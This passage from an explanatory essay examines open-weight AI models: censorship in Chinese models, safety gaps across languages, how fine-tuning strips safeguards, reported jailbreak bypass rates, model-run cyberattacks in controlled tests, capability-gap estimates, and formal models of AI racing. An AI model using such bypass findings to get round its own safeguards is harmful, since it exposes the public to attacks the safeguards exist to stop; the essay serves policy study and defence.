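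The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has also compared Chinese models' answers with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In an earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

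The Commerce Department, which published these results, also promotes American AI abroad. When NIST released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. The government's interest is not a good reason to dismiss the finding, since independent researchers have found the same kind of censorship. There is more reason to doubt Lutnick's conclusion, because a model's answers about Taiwan are weak evidence of whether a hospital in Brazil can rely on it.

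Adding countries to AI development brings in the preferences of their governments as well as their citizens. It also makes the safety of different models harder to compare. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. But the Chinese models also refused to repeat criticisms of China that appear in mainstream reporting, so some of their apparent caution came from censorship. Someone who compared only refusal rates could mistake that censorship for safety.

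### Safety in other languages

A model's safeguards may work well in English and poorly in a language with little training text. Most testing of multilingual models still takes place in English, according to a Brookings essay on AI safety in Africa, although safety institutes have begun joint tests in several languages. The essay raises the concern that models could produce misinformation in languages that nobody checks.

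Testing in English can mislead even when the other language is widely spoken. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models nearly always either helped with a political question or plainly refused when asked in English. In Chinese, 23% of their answers did neither, and some of these sent the user to official channels. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed these answers. But the experiment concerned political requests, and English and Chinese both have enormous amounts of training text, so it cannot show whether a model that refuses to help with a poison in English would also refuse in Hausa.

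Tse and colleagues point out that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model for a language that its original developer neglects. They also warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. A local team could therefore make a model much better at Hausa and, without meaning to, more likely to help with a crime. Better fluency doesn't show that the gap in safety between languages has narrowed. To test whether it has, researchers would have to give the model the same dangerous and harmless requests in Hausa and in a well-supported language such as English, both before and after fine-tuning.

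### Dependence on the supplier

Communities that adapt someone else's model still depend on its developer. The Brookings essay argues that open models can entrench this imbalance in Africa, because developers alone decide what to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, said in January 2025 that requests for access to models were met with scepticism. Developers can also retreat from openness, as the essay says OpenAI and Mistral had done.

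Many African developers also lack the hardware to change a model. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, 1% had graphics processors (the chips that train and run most AI models) on site and 4% paid to use them in the cloud. The rest worked on standard laptops or relied on free services with tight limits.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more hopeful about open weights. Gomes argues that countries unable to train their own models can download smaller ones, adapt them to local needs and run them on ordinary servers, so their data can stay in the country. But Gomes concedes that being able to run a foreign model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train or align one.

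Both accounts can be right. A foreign company can't switch off a model whose weights a ministry has already downloaded, but it can decline to release the next version. A country that wants a say in how the next model behaves needs its own developer, a share in a joint project or something to bargain with. The Brookings essay suggests that African researchers could pool their computing power and specialise in testing models in African languages, which might persuade developers to grant them access.

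### Whose adaptations?

Adapting a model to a community's values can mean teaching it views that many people consider wrong. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately did not filter the values in their survey data. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to jobs than women, their system generated training examples defending that view. The fine-tuned models moved closer to their countries' values on most cultural measures but hardly changed on gender equality, possibly because the safety norms already in the model limited the change. People may differ on whether those norms protected women or imposed foreign values, and a national average can hide the views of women who disagree with it.

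Retraining can also remove restrictions that a government wanted. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's open models generated a claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model trained on its outputs generated a claim that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Many people would welcome that change, but others can use similar methods to make a model generate praise for a dictator or help with a weapon, which is why Gomes calls the equalising potential of open weights and their security risks inseparable.

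Countries could, in principle, let each community decide how a model talks about marriage or mourning, since this mostly affects the people who use it. They could still agree that every model must refuse to help make a pathogen, since that refusal protects people everywhere. Published weights don't enforce this division, because anyone able to retrain a model on marriage can also try to retrain it on pathogens. A developer could instead offer fine-tuning only on its own servers and reject dangerous data, but it would then also decide which values a community may teach the model.

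## Can dangerous capabilities be contained once model weights are public?

The main argument against publishing weights is that it causes proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, including some that nobody can hold to rules. The argument depends on four claims: the developer cannot take the weights back, users can get around the safeguards, the model is good enough to make attacks easier, and defenders will not be ready by the time attackers have it. All four must be true for a release to do serious harm. A release does little damage, for example, if the model is too weak to help attackers even without safeguards, or if everyone has already fixed the flaws it could find.

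### Recall and safeguards

When OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o, nobody could use that version any more. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A platform can stop hosting a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

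Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filter out. Other safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse, come from training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable such safeguards.

Closed models can have the same weakness. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and others compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting weights does not fix the more fundamental vulnerability. But a closed developer can reject the training data or close the customer's account, which it cannot do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

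Attackers often have few effective safeguards to remove. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

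GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, does have safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues published this work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the British government's experience with GLM-5.2 makes the findings easier to believe.

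### Can developers make safeguards last?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous information in its weights. If the developer instead filters dangerous texts out of the training data, an attacker has to train the model on the subject, which should be harder than undoing refusal training.

Dangerous capabilities have been contained in some experiments. Casper and colleagues cite models that were trained on filtered data and withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once. They also note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, an attacker's main obstacle is finding the right texts to train on. Nobody knows how large that obstacle is, though it would presumably stop a novice more often than a trained virologist.

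Another weakness of filtering is that a model may be able to look up what was removed from its training data. O'Brien and others found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model that knows nothing about a field might be bad at finding the right paper, as people are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

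The results also depend on what the developer wants to remove. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering, and it works poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack programs and repair them. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway.

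In tamper-resistant training, the developer lets the model learn dangerous material, then trains it further so that later attempts to bring out harmful behaviour fail. Researchers who design these methods often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps, and Casper and colleagues say that leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences probably fail partly because designers train their models against a narrow range of attacks, and attackers can choose others.

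Few developers test whether their open-weight models can be made dangerous. Casper and colleagues found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see what it could do. Without that test, a developer doesn't know how the model will behave after a hostile user has modified it.

### What open-weight models can do

The strongest evidence that open-weight models are dangerous comes from cybersecurity. AISI had GLM-5.2 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The institute estimates the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, the model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real, well-protected network would be harder to attack.

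GLM-5.3 came out two months later and did better. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from an openly available model. However, completing an attack at least once is a low bar, and the model never completed the other ten.

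A test on real software is more worrying. Developers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. In an offline test environment, and without human help, the model built webpages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It failed against Chrome, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

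The low cost of running open-weight models weakens the argument that expensive hardware will keep the largest ones out of most attackers' hands. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models used for comparison. Those prices are for using someone else's hardware, and a hosting company could notice an attack and report it. An attacker who wants privacy still needs their own machines, but running a model privately is also getting easier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.

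### The capability gap

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders some warning. How much warning they get depends on the capability gap, which is how far in time the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI measured the gap by finding earlier closed models that had done about as well as open-weight models on the same tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cybersecurity tests. Other estimates cover general ability, including Raschka's and the one in Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured the gap in both cybersecurity and general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

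| Source and date | What was tested | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
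| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | Several, since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of these numbers differ only because people measured between different dates. AISI counted the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. Lee and Barry counted up to mid-October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for several weeks. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their index, just above the 157 of GPT-5.4, a closed model from March, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The two models were released between five and six months apart, well within AISI's range.

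Raschka's figure for the gap also grew from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 93 days on 3 December, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The time between releases is more useful for preparing a defence, because attackers can start on the day the weights come out.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability, although the table might suggest the opposite for open-weight models. It matched a closed model from February in cybersecurity but an older one, from December, in general ability. Developers also have different priorities, so the best open-weight model for general work is not necessarily the best for hacking. For example, Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, as described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

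The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws. That was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model released only about two months earlier. On Lee and Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 was much further behind the frontier, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on that index come from only a few tests.

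It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In cybersecurity, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat by the summer of 2026. But on general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months the following May. All of these estimates compare models that the researchers could test. If a closed developer keeps a stronger model to itself, the real gap is longer, but that does not help defenders who can't use that model.

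### How much time do defenders need?

A capability gap of six months is only dangerous if defenders need longer than that. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a closed model learns to find a new kind of flaw in January and that an open-weight model matches it in July. If hospitals, banks and software companies need nine months to prepare, they will be ready in October:

exposed time = preparation time − capability gap = 9 − 6 = 3 months

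At the low end of AISI's range, four months, defenders would be exposed for five months. At the high end, seven months, they would be exposed for two. The calculation assumes that defenders begin work in January with access to the closed model. If they get access two months late, they are exposed for five months instead of three. They also don't all finish at the same time. A browser company may ship a repair within weeks, while a hospital with old equipment may never install it.

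In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Around the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had between four and five months before anyone could download a model nearly as good.

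In late June, the best open-weight model in AISI's tests only matched closed models from February or earlier, before the large jump that Mythos Preview brought. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap, and in backing a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence allies that such capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious actors. But Uren was right that restricting Mythos Preview could only delay the spread of its abilities.

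Defenders did use the delay. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Six months later, GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox in the experiment by Ament and colleagues by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Software companies therefore have to deliver repairs faster, as well as find and repair flaws faster, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw.

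An open-weight developer can give defenders extra time through staged release, offering the model to a limited group before publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. In the illustration above, a two-week delay would cut the exposed time from three months to two and a half. Z.ai also meant to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed them a month after the weights came out.

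OpenAI and Anthropic have no planned end date for such limits, and require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Researchers have also looked for options between restricted access and open release. A developer could keep some layers of the model on its own servers, lock the model to particular hardware or encrypt it so that users can run it only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues find all of these methods immature. Encrypted computing, for example, currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has. A user who depends on the developer in these ways doesn't have an open-weight model, so these methods can prolong the stage before release but cannot protect the model afterwards.

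Preparation takes much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. If a vaccine and the means to distribute it took three years, a capability gap of six months would leave people exposed for two and a half years, and doubling the gap would still leave them exposed for two. Small differences between estimates of the gap therefore matter very little in biology, although they matter a great deal in cybersecurity. To prevent biological misuse, developers would have to keep the capability out of the published model, so prevention depends heavily on whether data filtering works.

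### What does one more release add?

Releasing a dangerous model may not add much risk, because people may already have other ways of doing the same harm. The risk a release adds beyond those alternatives is called marginal risk, and estimates of it depend heavily on which alternatives they include.

For cybersecurity, the alternatives to a new open-weight model include human skill, ordinary hacking tools, closed models and earlier open-weight models. Open-weight models improved very quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the best of them at hacking in June, then Kimi K3 outperformed it in tests by NIST, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Each new release may add only a little risk compared with the model before it. A government that judged every release this way could approve all of them and end up with a large total risk that it would never have accepted in one step. It would be better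 to also compare each model with a fixed point, such as the open-weight models available a year earlier.

Attackers have misused closed models too, which makes comparing them with open-weight models harder. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites Anthropic's reports on criminal hacking with AI and on a cyber-espionage campaign that AI helped to run. Saxe thinks open-weight models matter more, because criminals could run them privately and use them at every stage of an attack without a company watching. The cases Anthropic reported were discovered partly because the attackers were using Anthropic's service. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, Z.ai would have had no records to examine. Published cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones, by an unknown amount.

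The clearest evidence of real harm from open models concerns images. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Every step of the proliferation argument holds in this case: developers cannot recall the models, users have removed the safeguards, the models are capable enough to produce the material, and no defence has stopped the abuse. Casper and colleagues also cite text models that people fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These are evidence of intent, but not of how many attacks succeeded because of them. For cyberattacks, the evidence about the newest open-weight models comes mostly from controlled tests.

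The evidence on biology is even thinner. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused no biology task, but this does not show that the model could enable a novice to make a weapon. People can already get information from textbooks, scientific papers and the internet, and they would still need materials and laboratory skill. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to compare how people with the new model and similar people with only those sources and older models perform on work that resembles the real task.

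There are still reasons to worry. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on SaferAI's biology tasks, and several closed developers said in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. Waiting for a confirmed attack before acting would make sense for a repairable harm, such as a stolen password, but much less for a pandemic.

### Does restriction push users out of sight?

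Opponents of restricting open weights argue that it would make things worse. In an April 2026 paper, Gomes predicts that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools in secret, depend more on foreign cloud companies or switch to providers not subject to Western rules. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes would rather build checks into the chips that run the models, and thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more people's use visible.

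Gomes offers three main pieces of evidence, none of which tests the prediction directly. The first is that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. This shows that some people evade hardware controls, but not how many others the controls stopped. Weights are also much easier to copy than chips, which makes evasion more likely but means that it wouldn't require a smuggling network.

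The second is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that employees get around workplace bans, but the developer of a public chatbot can still monitor use that employees hide from their employer.

Gomes also points to the more than two million public models on Hugging Face and to programs that run models on personal computers, where cloud monitoring can't reach them. These grew while weights were freely available, so they cannot be evidence of what restriction would do. They also suggest a problem with the argument, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home is already unmonitored, and a restriction that moved this person to a hosted service would make their activity more visible. Restriction reduces visibility only if it drives people away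 from monitored services.

Restricting a model can push its users to another, as it did when Hugging Face's security team switched to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in because of filters on American models. The team was defending itself, so the switch did no harm, but it shows how easily users can move when a capable substitute is available. Whether restrictions displace users therefore depends mostly on whether such a substitute exists, including in other countries.

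The argument that one country's ban does not bind another has much better support. A US law could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A rough estimate from Raschka's figures is that the gap on 3 December would still have been 93 days if a ban had stopped American developers from publishing any weights, because the best open-weight model was Chinese.

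If Chinese developers had published no open-weight models, the leading one would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and the gap would have been 177 days. The extra 84 days are nearly as long as the exposed period in the illustration above, though Raschka measures general ability, not hacking. The estimate also doesn't account for how developers would have reacted. American companies might have published stronger models to replace the Chinese ones, or weaker models because they had less competition. A ban in the country that leads open-weight development could give defenders some extra time, while a ban elsewhere would give them very little. Even if both governments agreed to a ban, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation, and only later models could be delayed.

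## Do more developers and more openness increase the pressure to cut safety?

A developer that fears losing to a rival may test its models less thoroughly or release them sooner. If so, each new developer could make all the others less careful, and openness could have the same effect by helping developers that are behind keep up. Researchers can't rerun the past few years with fewer companies or without published weights, so they have studied the question mostly through formal models, in which they specify what each competitor wants and knows and then calculate what it would do. Different assumptions lead to very different conclusions about openness.

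### Why a narrow lead can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

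Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so undercutting the leader is worth at most s − D to it. If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore undercuts if

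s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking the runner-up is D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e. For example, if the margin D is 0.3 and the enmity e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. It would prefer to be safer, but then the runner-up could win by being reckless.

With n teams, the expected margin between the top two is m/(n + 1). As long as m is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is

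risk = 1 − m / (e(n + 1))

which is also the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If m and e are both 1, the risk is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Halving m with two teams squeezes their capabilities together, halves the average lead and also raises the risk to 5/6. Halving e as well brings it back to 2/3, because the runner-up now loses only half as much when the leader wins.

Openness could narrow the leader's lead, because published weights and methods help followers catch up. But it could also lower enmity, because a developer may feel less threatened by a rival whose work it can use. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging teams. By their formula, if sharing halves the typical lead, it must also halve enmity to keep the risk the same.

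The high risks in these examples come partly from setting m to 1, which makes cutting safety as useful as a large advantage in skill. If m is 4, skill matters much more, and the risk with two teams and full enmity falls to 23%. The model is more useful for predicting whether risk rises or falls than for estimating its size.

### Is it safer to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to the examples above and a few more.

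| Teams | m | e | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety decides the race only if two teams are almost level, and a team that knows nothing can't tell whether they are. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so the outcome is dangerous mainly if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even two very capable teams will cut safety if they are close. Full knowledge is therefore more dangerous than partial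 knowledge when skill matters a lot, as in the last row, but safer when skill matters less and enmity is low.

This seems to count against openness about capabilities, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed two assumptions and got a different answer. In the older model, the team with the slightly higher score always wins, and only the winner's AI can do harm. In their model of two competitors, a small lead only improves the odds of winning, and the loser's AI can also do harm. They call a race more decisive the more a small lead improves those odds.

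Revealing competitors' capabilities eases the pressure to cut safety if they turn out to be far apart and increases it if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, and is often safer in races where luck matters more. They also found that the risk rises if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that cut more corners on safety, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

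Small leads in AI have not been very decisive commercially so far, since open-weight models that trail the frontier by months are among the most used on OpenRouter. That could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead quickly grows into a large one. The danger from developers that fall behind is clearer, because a weaker model can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. With many developers, the risk could therefore depend more on the least careful one than on the leader.

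### What openness does to the leader

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about safety techniques and a project's goals is probably good in both the short and the long term. But openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose if it used any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. For example, a six-month pause to fix a dangerous flaw would erase a three-month lead but not a two-year one.

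The same openness speeds up progress, which could help people who would not live long enough to benefit from slower progress. It also spreads knowledge, which makes it harder for a few developers to keep the gains to themselves. Bostrom expects the short-term effects to be mostly good, but says the judgement of long-term effects may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or all future people. Someone who gives great weight to future generations has more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe.

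Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about an extreme form of openness. In Gan's model, several AI labs compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by hurrying, so hurrying would not improve its chance of the prize. Each lab would also take account of all the danger its research added, because that research would advance every lab's models. The labs would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group.

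Gan acknowledges that real openness falls short of this. Developers publish after a delay, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Open-weight developers also usually withhold their training data and code. Partial openness can help rivals catch up while still rewarding whoever is first, which is the situation that worries Bostrom. The danger may therefore be greatest somewhere between full secrecy and full publication, although neither Bostrom nor Gan shows where.

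### Do more developers make the race faster?

Adding developers raises the risk in most of these models, for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety.

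When more than a certain number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some company leaders warn about the dangers of AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on developing it. Common rules would let firms slow down without falling behind.

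Extra resources always speed up development in this model. If there are few firms, each may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk, but if there are many, the extra money makes the race more dangerous. A country that subsidises its developer could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many firms are competing.

Gan instead gives every new lab its own computing power and asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, so it usually lowers the total danger. If a single rule set the pace for all labs, they would accept another month as long as it cut the danger by more than r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab that sets its own pace demands a cut of at least

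N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate counts N times because a lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds. The rest of the formula is what the lab hopes to win from its rivals by arriving early. In Gan's main example, three labs under a common rule accept a month of delay that cuts the danger (measured as cumulative hazard) by 0.25 percentage points, while three racing labs demand 8.3.

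Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two racing labs would take about 28 months to cross that period, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Under a common rule, three labs would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

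These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that speed. Gan's main version also assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. When Gan instead had each additional lab add its own danger, each lab could slow down as the field grew, but total risk still rose from one lab to five in every case.

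Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With m at 6 and e at 0.5, their formula gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But real developers know a good deal about each other from published scores and released models, so this case may not describe them well.

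### Are trailing developers more dangerous than close rivals?

New developers usually start behind, and openness can help them catch up. Whether catching up is dangerous depends on what they would do if they stayed behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a new technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy it early to gain an advantage over the other. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

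A state that is far behind has little to gain from cutting safety, since it would probably lose anyway, and two states that are level each have a fair chance of winning without taking large risks. The danger arises when a state is somewhat behind a bitter enemy, because it might win, but only by taking large risks. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to stop its rival from taking those risks. Stafford and colleagues conclude that helping the trailing state catch up lowers the risk in this case, but raises it when enmity is moderate or the trailing state is too weak to compete.

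This partly contradicts the older model, in which a narrower lead is always worse when every developer knows how far along the others are. In that model, the runner-up never wins and only frightens the leader into taking fewer precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the runner-up can win by taking risks. If Chinese developers are only months behind American ones and the two governments are bitter enemies, helping the Chinese catch up might make them more cautious. If the governments are only moderately hostile, the same help would make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured enmity on the scale these models use, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

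Competitors may also respond to better safety research by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy more dangerous versions of it, although large enough improvements always reduce the risk. In Gan's example, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Developers who share safety techniques would probably still reduce the danger in such a race, but by less than they might expect.

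### Can rivals slow down together?

Competitors that can watch each other over time may be able to slow down without a government forcing them to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their research speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below that maximum. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can avoid all danger by pacing themselves, advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

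A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and identify three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either could earn more by racing whatever the other did.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm paces if it expects the other to respond in kind, and races if it expects the other to keep racing.
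- If it is above (1 − g)α, the firms can still sustain pacing, but constant racing breaks down. Even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

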